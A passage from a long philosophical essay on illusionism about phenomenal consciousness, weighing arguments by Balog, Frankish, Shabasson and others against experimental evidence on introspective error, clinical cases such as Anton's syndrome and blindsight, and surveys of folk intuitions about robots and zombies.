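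- **Infallible in practice.** Primitive introspection never goes wrong in our world, but it does in some possible world. Then the experience and our awareness of it are distinct, No-Gap is false, and illusionism is at least coherent.
- **Infallible in principle.** Primitive introspection doesn't go wrong in any possible world. Beghetto argues that in this case it can't get anything right either, because there is no standard that it could fail to meet. It therefore doesn't count as knowledge.

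Giustina's argument requires acquaintance with an experience to be a kind of knowledge. She points out that if your friend has tasted papaya and you haven't, your friend knows something you can learn only by tasting it.

It is doubtful that infallibility in principle rules out knowledge. Nobody can be wrong in thinking "I exist", yet people know that they exist. Beghetto could answer that "I exist" is a judgment whose content might have been false, since the thinker might not have existed, whereas primitive introspection involves no judgment. But this would only be a reason to stop calling primitive introspection "knowledge". Giustina could give up the word and still say that your friend has been aware of a taste that you have never been aware of.

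### Concepts that contain what they are about

Balog argues against illusionism from her account of phenomenal concepts, on which a thought about a present pain contains the pain. For illusionism to be true, the introspective concept of the pain must occur without the pain, which is impossible on her account.

Balog thinks illusionists hide the problem by describing introspection from the outside, in terms of representations and their functions. In the first person, their claim becomes "I am aware of q but q doesn't exist", where q is an experience. The illusionist might prefer to say "I am aware of what appears to be q but q doesn't exist." She replies that you understand the words "what appears to be q" only through your awareness of that appearance, and that an experience doesn't need to be anything more than an appearance.

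Balog compares this with Descartes's argument that he could not be deceived about the fact that he was thinking. If you reflect on your thought that new intelligent species might come into being, you can't be wrong that you are having a thought, or mistake it for one about maple syrup, because your awareness contains the thought. She holds that you know you are angry in the same way. If we couldn't trust this kind of awareness, we couldn't be sure of what we were thinking from one moment to the next, and reasoning would break down. An illusionist could limit the doubt to experience, but would then have to explain why awareness of experience is so much less reliable than awareness of thought.

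Frankish replies that a concept can contain something without being about it. Elsewhere he says that adding iron filings to a representation wouldn't make it represent iron. Some further fact has to explain why a thought that contains a pain is about the pain, let alone about its felt quality.

Balog's argument also depends on the principle that appearance is reality. She is a physicalist, so she believes that the pain inside the thought is a brain state. An illusionist can agree that the thought contains a brain state, and therefore that the state exists, but deny that the state has a feel. Containment alone doesn't show that it has one, so her argument also needs the premise that whatever appears to have a feel has one.

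Balog's other challenge is harder to meet. If there are no phenomenal properties, it is unclear what our concepts of them are about. People can form the concept of a unicorn by combining the concepts of a horse and a horn, but the concept of how red looks doesn't seem to have parts. Balog argues that if such concepts refer to properties that nothing has, it is a miracle that we singled out so many of them. If they refer to nothing, they are "meaningless mental junk", which they don't appear to be.

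Frankish suspects that phenomenal concepts have more structure than introspection reveals. The concept of pain may have an emotional part, for example, since people with pain asymbolia recognise their pains but aren't distressed by them. He also suggests that a phenomenal concept might combine the ability to recognise a certain brain state with a mistaken theory of what that state is. A séance guest who believes in ectoplasm forms a concept in this way by pointing at something and saying "that kind of ectoplasm". The guest may be able to recognise the stuff again, even though it isn't ectoplasm. This shows how people could have a meaningful concept that nothing fits, but it doesn't yet explain where the mistaken theory would get the idea of a felt quality.

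### Is realism the incoherent view?

Shabasson turns the charge of incoherence against realists. He divides phenomenal consciousness into a felt state, such as a pain, and the person's awareness of that state, and argues that there is no coherent way to fit the two together.

Shabasson imagines a chamber that makes you wrong about what you are feeling. It has two settings. On the first, you spend ten minutes in excruciating pain, but a machine makes you aware of it as intense pleasure, and you remember it as pleasure afterwards. On the second, you are in a state of pleasure but are aware of it as excruciating pain. He bets you would choose the first. If so, only the awareness matters, and the felt state contributes nothing to what the ten minutes are like for you.

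We could then keep the awareness without the felt state, but it would no longer be awareness of anything. Keeping the felt state without the awareness doesn't help either. Shabasson adapts an example from Frankish in which you need knee surgery and can choose between two anaesthetics. The old one prevents pain, while the new one lets the pain occur but stops you from being aware of it in any way. You would have no reason to care which one you got, so there doesn't seem to be anything it is like to have a pain that nobody is aware of.

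Believers in acquaintance can agree with all of this, because they hold that a felt state and an infallible awareness of it always occur together. Shabasson objects that any definition of a felt state would then be circular, since part of being a felt state would be that the person knows it is one. He compares this to defining a cow as anything that Prince Charles knows to be a cow. To find out whether Wendy is a cow, you would have to find out whether Prince Charles knows that she is, and he can know this only if she is a cow. Shabasson concludes that nothing could meet such a condition, so there are no felt states.

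The argument has a gap, because something can be essential to a thing without being part of its definition. For example, we can define a flat triangle by its three straight sides, and it follows that its angles add up to 180 degrees. A realist can similarly define a felt state as one that is like something for the person, and say that knowledge of it necessarily follows. Shabasson objects that leaving the knowledge out of the definition would allow felt states to occur without it, but they couldn't if being in a felt state guarantees knowing about it.

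The realist would still have to explain why having a feel guarantees knowledge of it. Levine, who believes in qualia, finds that he can neither separate the reddishness of an experience from the awareness of it nor say coherently how the two are joined. "I wish I had the right story to tell", he writes. Shabasson allows that there may be an explanation that humans cannot understand, and therefore claims only that illusionism is probably true.

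### Where the argument stops

Nida-Rümelin, a realist about experience, holds that being in pain and being aware of being in pain are the same thing. In her view, this awareness involves no reflection, introspection or concepts, so there is no step at which a mistake could occur.

Frankish replies that he can't see how physical properties, as science describes them, could reveal themselves in this way to a physical system. As a physicalist, he concludes that the sense of being directly acquainted with experience is part of the illusion. Nida-Rümelin could agree about ordinary physical properties, since she thinks that phenomenal consciousness doesn't fit the standard scientific picture of the world. She even grants that theoretical considerations would favour illusionism if it were a possible view. They largely agree that direct acquaintance doesn't fit with conventional physicalism, but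 she is more confident of acquaintance and he of physicalism. Frankish says that at this point they are "close to bedrock".

Neither Nida-Rümelin nor Frankish can persuade the other with their best evidence. If Nida-Rümelin attends to a pain and finds its felt quality undeniable, Frankish will say that this is how the illusion would strike her. If neuroscientists explained every judgment she makes about the pain, she could accept the explanation but say that it left out the pain. Frankish hopes that people who understood the mechanisms in enough detail would come to see their inner lives differently, as someone who learns how a magic trick works can begin to see manipulations instead of a miracle. Nida-Rümelin might come to see her inner life that way too, but her view implies that she would then be worse at describing her experience.

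## Experiments and clinical cases on errors of introspection

Frankish and Nida-Rümelin can each explain what a person finds when attending to a pain, so attending more closely won't settle their disagreement. Experiments provide a different kind of evidence by comparing what people say about their own minds with something psychologists can check independently, such as what was on a screen or which of two pictures a person picked. If people are often wrong, illusionists gain some support, but how much depends on what people are wrong about.

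### Explaining one's own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

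In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean" and "moon" together made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Cues of this kind doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. But when the students explained their answers, they almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually guess at a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and mistake the guess for introspection.

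Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. Some of the passers-by may also have been too embarrassed to admit that position had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the stocking study tested whether people knew the causes of a decision, not whether they could introspect the process of deciding. Nisbett and Wilson also thought that people do know their current sensations. Their work is therefore a weak precedent for illusionism, which is about the part of the mind they exempted.

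In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individual people making mistakes. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13 per cent. Even with later reports included, they detected no more than 26 per cent of the switches.

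Most participants were about as confident and detailed when explaining a choice they hadn't made as when explaining one they had. Some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had. A participant who picked a blonde woman's face and then claims to have chosen it for the dark hair can't be reporting the original reason. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

Many participants may have noticed the switch and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people, who chose between pictures on a computer while a camera measured their pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. On 8 of 30 trials, the computer displayed the rejected picture as the chosen one, and participants looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice. Their pupils widened more on these trials whether or not they reported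 the switch. After the experiment, participants also identified switches they hadn't mentioned at the time.

Grassi and colleagues conclude that choice blindness is mostly a reluctance to speak up. Their participants' later identifications support this better than the pupil responses do, since a pupil can respond to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of. Their participants also had a better chance of noticing than Johansson's, who had watched an experimenter apparently hand them the card they had just pointed to. Johansson's participants would have needed some confidence to say that the card had changed. People might also have come to prefer the new picture when they saw it, in which case the reasons they gave could be true of their new preference.

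Other studies suggest that people can introspect much more accurately. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), researchers repeated the choice-blindness experiment but had an expert help some participants describe how they had made their choice. These participants detected 80 per cent of the switches. The help may have improved their introspection, or just given them longer to memorise the chosen face.

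In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues measured the accuracy of introspection without deceiving participants. In their main task, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained each person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is a perfect match.

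About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Across five studies with 1,144 participants in all, those who made the choices described them more accurately than observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people only guess at their reasons as an outsider would.

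These results are compatible with the stocking study. People choosing a home think about its size and can later recall doing so, but hardly anyone choosing stockings thinks about which pair is on the right.

### How much of the world looks coloured

Errors about the causes of a choice are very different from errors about experience. Research on vision is more relevant, because most people believe they see a wide, detailed scene in full colour, and experiments suggest that they take in much less.

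The best-known evidence is change blindness. An experimenter alternates two versions of a photograph with a brief blank screen between them. Something large, such as an aeroplane's engine, appears in only one version, yet viewers often search for a long time before they find it. The blank hides the flicker that would otherwise draw the eye. The psychologist Susan Blackmore co-wrote an early paper on the effect in 1995. Blackmore (2016), in *Delusions of consciousness*, argues that people think they hold a detailed picture in their minds when they are relying on their ability to look again. They find detail wherever they look, so they assume it was there all along.

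However, failing to notice a change doesn't prove that someone saw little. A viewer might see each version in full but fail to compare them, because the second version replaces the first before the viewer has stored it.

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, avoided this problem to some extent by removing colour and not restoring it. They had 160 people look around filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. The first four scenes were normal. Seven seconds into the fifth, colour began to fade from everything outside a circle around the point where the person was looking. Five seconds later everything outside the circle was entirely grey, and it stayed grey for another eight seconds.

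The researchers then asked increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the person had noticed anything different about the colours. Each participant saw a circle in one of four sizes.

| Radius of the coloured circle | Participants who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

The smallest circle covered less than 5 per cent of the visual field. When the researchers put people back in the scene and pointed out the grey, they could all see it, so the limits of the eye don't explain the result. In another experiment, 20 people watched for the loss of colour, but on average they did not reliably detect it when it began more than about 37.5° from where they were looking.

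People may have been aware of the grey and forgotten it, or been aware of it but unable to use that awareness to answer questions. Cohen and colleagues concede that their method may be unable to rule this out. They think forgetting is unlikely, because it would be strange to see colour vanish from 95 per cent of the world and immediately forget it.

The brain might also fill in the missing colour from what it already knows about the scene, a possibility that matters more for illusionism. *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026) followed up the experiment by investigating the role of memory. If the brain fills in colour, a person who says that the whole scene looked colourful is wrong about the scene but right about their experience. If it doesn't, they are wrong about both. We can't tell which is the case from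 the virtual-reality experiment, because it recorded only what was on the display and what people said about it. Cohen and colleagues mention that some researchers see no need for filling in and think that the impression of rich experience is mistaken.

### Seeing more than one says

People also make the opposite mistake. In a 1999 experiment, viewers counted basketball passes in a film while a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game, and about half said they had noticed nothing unusual. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and usually infer that these viewers didn't see the gorilla.

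In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested that inference in five experiments with more than 25,000 participants. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one side for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of these 107 people, 63.6 per cent answered correctly, compared with the half or so expected from guessing.

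In a larger version of the experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance. In two other experiments, a shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often some squares bounced off the edges. Those who denied noticing it did slightly better than chance when asked about its colour and shape, but not when asked which side it had been on.

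To find out why people denied noticing, the researchers sometimes asked the same question when there was no extra object. This let them separate how well people could detect the object from how willing they were to say "yes". Let H be the proportion who said "yes" when there was an extra object, and F the proportion who said "yes" when there wasn't. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve.

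- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In the last experiment, H was 0.71 and F was 0.073, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.0 and a bias of 0.45. A positive bias means that people tended to answer "no". They may have been unsure what they saw, or worried that saying they had noticed the object would suggest they had neglected their task.

The results describe groups, so they don't show that every person who denied seeing the line had some information about it. A score of 63.6 per cent could mean that about 27 per cent of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, or that everyone had a faint idea. Nartker and colleagues prefer to think of awareness as a matter of degree.

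Nartker and colleagues also concede that people might have used unconscious information to answer, but they tentatively favour the view that people consciously saw something of the object, because voluntarily reporting a colour or shape is normally good evidence of consciously seeing it. If they are right, the grey surroundings in the virtual-reality study may have gone unnoticed less often than the table suggests. They also point out that questions like Cohen's invite a cautious "no", and that people may not want to contradict an answer they have just given.

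This result does not clearly favor either side of the debate about illusionism. It is further evidence that people are unreliable judges of what they experience. But if these people saw more than they reported, reports can underestimate experience, and a realist will take that as evidence that there was an experience to underestimate. An illusionist will say that they had information that was good enough for a forced choice but too weak to make them say "yes".

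### Careful introspection of the present moment

In all these experiments, people were busy with something else or had to answer after the event. Realists often claim only that we know our experience when we attend to it. Schwitzgebel denied even this in his 2008 article *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, arguing that people make gross mistakes about their current experience in favourable conditions, with plenty of time to reflect.

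One of Schwitzgebel's examples is the clarity of vision. Many people think they see a broad area sharply, with some blurring at the edges. But if you keep your eyes fixed straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, it has to come surprisingly close to the centre before you can tell which card it is. He also asks readers to picture the front of their house and say whether the image has colour everywhere or only in the parts they are thinking about, and whether it is as detailed as seeing. Many people become unsure, although the image is supposedly in front of them while they answer. Philosophers also disagree about whether thinking has a distinctive feel beyond any images and inner speech that accompany it. Some insist that it does, but others find no such feel when they attend to their own thinking.

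Some of these examples are stronger than others. The playing card example shows that people misjudge what they can identify, but a realist could say that the edge of vision looks vivid and carries little information. Philosophers who disagree about thought might have different experiences or mean different things by "feel". Schwitzgebel doubts that people's experiences differ that much, since people behave similarly and have similar brains.

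He has also written about people who seem to have been wrong about which sense they were using. Some blind people can detect a wall before they touch it, and many used to say they felt a pressure on their faces. In the 1940s, researchers at Cornell University had a few blind and blindfolded people walk towards obstacles. Covering their faces made little difference, but they walked into things when their ears were blocked, because they had been relying on echoes. They might still have felt something on their faces, produced in the brain by the sounds, so they may have been wrong only about the source of the feeling.

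The psychologist Russell Hurlburt is more hopeful about introspection. He thinks people do badly at it because they generalise about their experience instead of describing particular moments. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, a person carries a beeper that goes off at random about six times a day, and notes down what they were experiencing just before each beep. Within a day, an interviewer goes through each moment with them and tries to separate what was there from what they assume must have been there. People get better at this over several days.

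Participants are often surprised by what they find. Some who were sure they always think in words discover that they rarely do. In a 2008 study of 30 students, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt found inner speech in about a quarter of the sampled moments, but the share for individual students ranged from zero to three quarters.

Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tested Hurlburt's experience-sampling method by interviewing a volunteer they called Melanie, and published the interviews with their arguments in 2007. Schwitzgebel accepted that the method was better than ordinary introspection, but doubted many details of Melanie's reports because she might have misremembered, or let her assumptions and the interviewers' questions shape what she said. For a long time nobody could check such reports against anything else. In 2016, Hurlburt and colleagues trained five people in the method and then sampled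 their experience in a brain scanner. A part of the brain that processes sound was more active when they reported spontaneous inner speech, and less active when they silently repeated words on instruction. The study was small, but it suggests that the reports reflect a real difference. Illusionists can accept this, because they agree that introspection responds to real brain states and dispute only whether those states have a felt quality.

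Blackmore, who has trained her introspection through decades of meditation, draws the more radical conclusion that a unified stream of consciousness exists only while we are asking about it. Others have compared this to a fridge light, which is on every time we open the door. Whenever Blackmore asks herself whether she is conscious now, the answer is yes. She then asks what she was conscious of a moment ago. In one example, she asked this while climbing a steep path and counting her steps. She remembered the crunch of her feet and the sun on her shoulders, and then that she had looked at her watch two steps earlier. She couldn't say whether she had been conscious of the watch at the time, and she thinks there is no fact about it.

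Hundreds of Blackmore's students have tried similar exercises, but their reports are weak evidence about their experience when nobody is asking about it. Blackmore remembered the watch clearly, as we would expect if she had been briefly conscious of it and then stopped thinking about it. She already shared Dennett's doubts about an inner theatre, and what meditators find may depend partly on what they have been taught to expect. She describes herself as not quite an illusionist in Frankish's sense. She is interested in mistaken theories about the self and the stream of consciousness, and she doesn't think the cold she feels in her fingers as she types is one of these mistakes.

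### Patients whose reports and abilities come apart

Brain damage can produce much larger errors. In Anton's syndrome, a person becomes blind, usually after a stroke destroys the visual areas on both sides of the brain, but insists that they can see. They describe a doctor's clothes wrongly and walk into furniture, and may blame these mistakes on poor light or lost glasses.

On the usual reading, these patients have no sight and falsely believe that they do, perhaps because the systems that would register the loss are damaged or cut off from the visual areas. If that is all that is happening, a person can sincerely judge that they are having visual experiences when they have none. But some patients may be having experiences of another kind. In 1995 Georg Goldenberg and colleagues described a woman with this condition who could still form visual images, and suggested that she mistook them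 for sight. In that case she was having experiences but was mistaken about their source. Many patients are also confused or have poor memory, so we should be careful about drawing conclusions about healthy people from these cases.

Blindsight looks like the reverse. A patient known as D.B. lost the vision in part of his visual field after surgeons removed some of his visual cortex. In the early 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues asked him to point to lights in the blind area, or to guess whether a shape there was an X or an O. He said he saw nothing and was only guessing, but he did far better than chance and was astonished to learn it.

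Most researchers take D.B. at his word and regard blindsight as unconscious perception. On this reading, blindsight involves no error of introspection and is evidence that a brain can represent things without phenomenal consciousness. Illusionists need to assume this, but most realists accept it too. Ian Phillips, who also worked on the inattentional blindness experiments, argues that people with blindsight have faint conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing. If he is right, D.B. was wrong about his experience, but his error was to deny experience that he had.

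People with pain asymbolia say that a pinprick hurts, and can tell where the pain is and whether it is sharp or dull, but it doesn't bother them. They may smile or laugh, and they don't pull away. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients, all with damage that included the insula, a region deep in the folds of the brain. The most common interpretation, which the philosopher Nikola Grahek argued for, is that these patients feel pain as a sensation but have lost the unpleasantness that normally comes with it. Colin Klein has proposed instead that they no longer care about their bodies in the way that makes pain matter, which would explain why some of them also ignore threats.

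These patients may be describing their pain correctly, but their condition suggests that the rest of us are wrong about ours. On Grahek's account, pain has at least two parts that brain damage can separate, even though it seems to be a single awful quality. This supports Dennett's claim that experiences which seem simple may not be. Weak illusionists can agree, since both parts would still be felt.

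### From particular mistakes to a total one

Some writers conclude from change blindness and similar findings that the visual world is a "grand illusion", meaning that visual experience is much less stable and detailed than people suppose. Frankish distinguishes this claim, which concerns how much experience people have, from illusionism, which concerns what experience is. Someone could believe that we see detailed colour out to the edges of our vision and still deny that any experience has a felt quality. A realist could accept that only a small patch in the middle of the visual field ever looks coloured and still hold that the redness in that patch is a real phenomenal property.

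Frankish thinks findings like change blindness support illusionism. If people often believe their visual experience is richer than it is, they can be mistaken about their own phenomenal consciousness. His case for illusionism depends on this possibility, which many people initially deny. The support is limited, though, because defenders of infallible acquaintance don't have to claim that anyone is infallible about how much they see.

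Frankish's other reason comes from Dennett. Suppose part of a picture keeps switching between white and brown, and you look at the picture for a minute before you notice. Dennett asks whether your colour qualia were changing during that minute. If you say yes, your qualia can change repeatedly without your noticing, so you don't know them as directly as you thought. If you say no, whether they change seems to depend on whether you notice, so they aren't independent of your judgments about them. If you say you don't know, you admit that you lack the special access to your own qualia that people are supposed to have. Like the case of the coffee tasters, this is a problem for the traditional idea of qualia. A more modest realist can say that the qualia were changing and that you need attention to notice the changes.

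Neither of these reasons shows that, because people misjudge the extent of their experience, they are also wrong to think they have phenomenal experience at all. In most of the experiments, researchers identify a mistake by comparing a report with something else, such as a photograph, a display or a later answer. Nobody has an independent way to measure whether an experience has a felt quality, so experiments of this kind cannot show whether phenomenal properties are real or illusory.

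Attention also affects the two mistakes differently. All 160 people in the virtual-reality study could see the grey once they paid attention to it, but paying attention to a toothache doesn't make its felt quality disappear, and usually makes it seem more obvious. Frankish expects this, since many visual illusions also survive close inspection. Those illusions are therefore a better comparison for his view than what people failed to notice in the virtual-reality study.

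Anton's syndrome is the closest clinical evidence comes to a total error of introspection. If the usual interpretation is right, a patient can be wrong about whether they have a whole class of experiences, not just about the details. But we call the patient mistaken because other people can see. An illusionist has to say that everyone is in a similar position for every sense, with no healthy person to compare them with.

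Schwitzgebel has probably done more than anyone to argue that introspection is unreliable, but he remains a realist about experience. He thinks we know that we have experience but are bad at saying what it is like. An illusionist can ask why we should trust introspection about whether experience exists when it is wrong about so many smaller questions. Schwitzgebel could answer that people often get the details of an event wrong but are right that it happened. Witnesses to a crash, for example, may disagree about the speed, the colours of the cars and who was driving, and still be right that there was a crash. The illusionist will reply that witnesses at a séance can also disagree about the details of a ghost when they are all wrong that there was one.

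Experiments establish that introspection works well for some things, such as the reasons people weigh when choosing a home, and badly for others. To know which group felt qualities belong to, we would need to know how the brain produces the judgment that an experience has a felt quality. We assess witnesses in a similar way. We trust witnesses to a crash because we know how people come to see and report crashes. Darkness and expectation can lead people at a séance to report a ghost when there is none, so we distrust their reports.

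## Surveys of what people and philosophers believe about consciousness

Frankish and Chalmers disagree about whether experiences have felt qualities, but both tend to assume that nearly everyone judges that they do. Surveys can test that assumption. If the illusion is built into human psychology, people who have never studied philosophy should make much the same judgments as philosophers. If only philosophers judge this way, illusionists should look for the cause in philosophical training rather than in the brain's introspective mechanisms. The results also matter to realists, who often appeal to how obvious phenomenal consciousness is.

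Chalmers assumed that problem intuitions are widespread. In a 2019 reply, Irvine argued that we should take seriously the possibility that some people don't have them. If some people do lack them, that would be a problem for most proposed solutions to the meta-problem, which appeal to mechanisms that every human brain is supposed to share.

People can be under an illusion without being puzzled by it, though. Someone who has never measured the lines in a visual illusion simply believes that one is longer. A finding that people don't think their experiences have felt qualities would therefore be stronger evidence against illusionism than a finding that they do think so but see nothing mysterious about it.

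### Can a robot see red?

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) gave philosophers and non-philosophers the same stories about a simple robot named Jimmy. In one story the robot picks out a red box and moves it, and in another it gets an electric shock. Some participants said whether Jimmy saw red or felt pain, and others answered the same questions about a human.

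Both groups agreed that the human saw red and felt pain. Most philosophers said the robot did neither. Non-philosophers tended to deny that it felt pain, but generally agreed that it saw red.

Philosophers treat seeing red and feeling pain as standard examples of phenomenal consciousness, so a robot that lacks it should lack both. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't group the two this way. They suggested that the everyday concept of experience depends on valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, which returns to their experiment, says the findings cast doubt on the claim that phenomenal states are obvious from first-person experience.

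The suggestion about valence has not held up well. Other researchers asked about smells and emotions and found that valence made no difference to what people attributed to a simple robot. They think the answers reflect how people think of robots more than how they think of experience.

Chalmers objects that "see" has two readings. In the functional sense, a robot sees red if it detects red things, and a dualist can agree that Jimmy sees red in this sense. He had already written in 1996 that "pain" is more likely than "see" to suggest the phenomenal reading, so he thinks the result is to be expected. He believes that many or most people have concepts of particular feelings, such as pain, but he is neutral on whether they have a general concept that covers them all.

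Sytsma (2018) defends the original interpretation in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extend the experiment across cultures in *No Problem* and argue that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread. Chalmers's objection about the meaning of "see" seems fair to me, but the experiment then gives realists no evidence that people find felt redness obvious.

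Sytsma later proposed that non-philosophers think of colours and pains as qualities that don't depend on the mind. For example, they think a red box's redness belongs to the box, not to their experience of it. If Sytsma is right, illusionists may be wrong about which mistake people make, since they say that people wrongly attribute felt qualities to their own mental states.

Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, also criticises the use of robots, but concludes that ordinary people do have a conception of qualia and think of them as physical. This conclusion would suit conventional physicalists better than it would suit Chalmers or Frankish.

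### Is pain just brain activity?

Díaz (2021), in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, asked about problem intuitions more directly, using pain because it seemed the experience most likely to trigger them. In the first of four online studies, 58 people read that a particular part of the brain is active whenever people feel pain, and that where the activity occurs determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a similar story about water and H2O.

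Afterwards, 81 per cent agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79 per cent agreed that the feeling of pain "is just" that activity. Their average ratings for pain and water did not differ significantly, although philosophers have often treated the two cases as very different.

The story might have pushed people towards agreeing, so Díaz repeated the study with 64 people and gave some of them less information or none, which made no significant difference. But when 60 people read a text contrasting subjective feelings with objective brain processes and describing the relationship between them as controversial, agreement fell to 47 per cent for the claim about explanation and 57 per cent for the claim that pain is just brain activity. Some of those who disagreed wrote that pain is more than neural activity, and about as many complained that the science is still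 at an early stage.

In the last study, 119 people rated four statements, two for and two against the view that pain is brain activity or can be explained by it. On the combined score, 41 per cent leaned towards seeing a problem, 48 per cent leaned against, and the rest were in the middle. People who thought the science was good or complete were less likely to see a problem. Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread, that they come from doubts about the science when they do occur, and that consciousness may not pose a hard problem.

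The figures do not support so strong a conclusion. A split of 41 to 48 per cent is nearly even, and the earlier drop in agreement shows how much the answers depend on wording. People who already think that pain is more than brain activity may also rate the science lower for that reason. Díaz tried to rule this out by measuring how much attention people pay to their inner lives, which made no significant difference to their answers. But the measure used statements such as one saying that examining your feelings helps to solve personal problems, which has little to do with noticing how a pain feels.

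Chalmers, in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020), expected to find problem intuitions in most people, or at least in most reflective people in contemporary Western cultures. Díaz found no significant effect of reflectiveness on these intuitions, but measured it with trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. People can answer such questions correctly without ever having thought about consciousness.

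In 2018 Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked people whether science could one day fully explain various mental phenomena. People were more doubtful about phenomena that involved subjective experience, but only 7 per cent disagreed that science could fully explain having headaches. Many people seem to find experience harder to explain than other things without thinking that it is beyond science.

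### Zombies and duplicates

Simply asking the public whether zombies are conceivable is no use. When Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, tried this in a preliminary study, a quarter of participants were neutral both on whether the scenario was conceivable and on whether it was contradictory. Another quarter gave inconsistent answers, such as that it was both conceivable and contradictory.

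In their main experiment, they asked people to imagine that scientists scan a person and build an exact physical copy that behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". The description called the copy a "zombie" for some participants and a "duplicate" for others. Of 638 participants, 247 passed the checks on attention and comprehension. The table covers the 188 of these who clearly accepted that the copy had a brain like the original's and behaved the same way.

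| Statement about the copy | Disagreed when it was a "zombie" | Disagreed when it was a "duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

Fischer and Sytsma think that "zombie" reminds people of the creatures in horror films, which lack experience, and that they can't fully suppress this association even when the story rules out rotting flesh. Only about a fifth of people denied that a "duplicate" would be conscious, so Fischer and Sytsma conclude that most people without philosophical training can't conceive of zombies, and that the zombie argument "does not get off the ground".

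The difference between the two words was not statistically significant for the last statement, which is based on Nagel's phrase. Answers to that statement also had little in common with answers to the other three. Many people apparently don't understand the phrase philosophers use to explain what they mean by consciousness. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the phrase refers to something everyone already recognises.

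Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, is unimpressed by the main result. Since a zombie lacks consciousness by definition, he expects people to be more likely to say that a "zombie" isn't conscious. Even he would say that a duplicate of him would be conscious. The zombie argument depends on whether a duplicate without consciousness is conceivable, and Fischer and Sytsma didn't ask about that in their main experiment.

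Liu (2022), in *All is Dark Inside*, adds that participants may not have understood the metaphor. "Dark" can mean gloomy or sinister, and nothing else in the story suggests that it is about consciousness. She proposes saying instead that in the copy's mind "the lights are on but nobody is home". Fischer and Sytsma had anticipated this worry and cited Peressini, who described the case to undergraduates in literal terms. Only 12 per cent thought there could be a person physically and behaviourally identical to them with no inner experience. Liu answers that these students may have been thinking about whether the laws of nature allow such a person, and Chalmers would agree that they do not.

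In *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, Frankish (2022) would be glad to see the word "zombie" disappear from the debate, but suspects that "duplicate" is biased in the other direction. To conceive of a zombie, people have to imagine a duplicate with only the original's physical properties, but they may instead imagine one that also has whatever those properties normally produce. A dualist who did this would say that the duplicate was conscious, so the four-fifths who didn't deny that it was may include many dualists. Similarly, some of Díaz's participants may have agreed that pain is "just" brain activity because they think brain activity causes it.

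Frankish also points out that even perfect data of this kind would only show how people conceive of consciousness. Showing that the conception is accurate would take a further argument. Fischer and Sytsma have given philosophers a good reason to avoid the word "zombie", but we still don't know how many people can conceive of zombies.

### Dualism in children and across cultures

Psychologists have done more research on intuitive dualism, the tendency to think of minds as separable from bodies. In 2004 Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund showed children a puppet play in which an alligator eats a mouse, then asked them what was still true of the dead mouse. Children were much more likely to say that it still loved its mother than that it still needed food.

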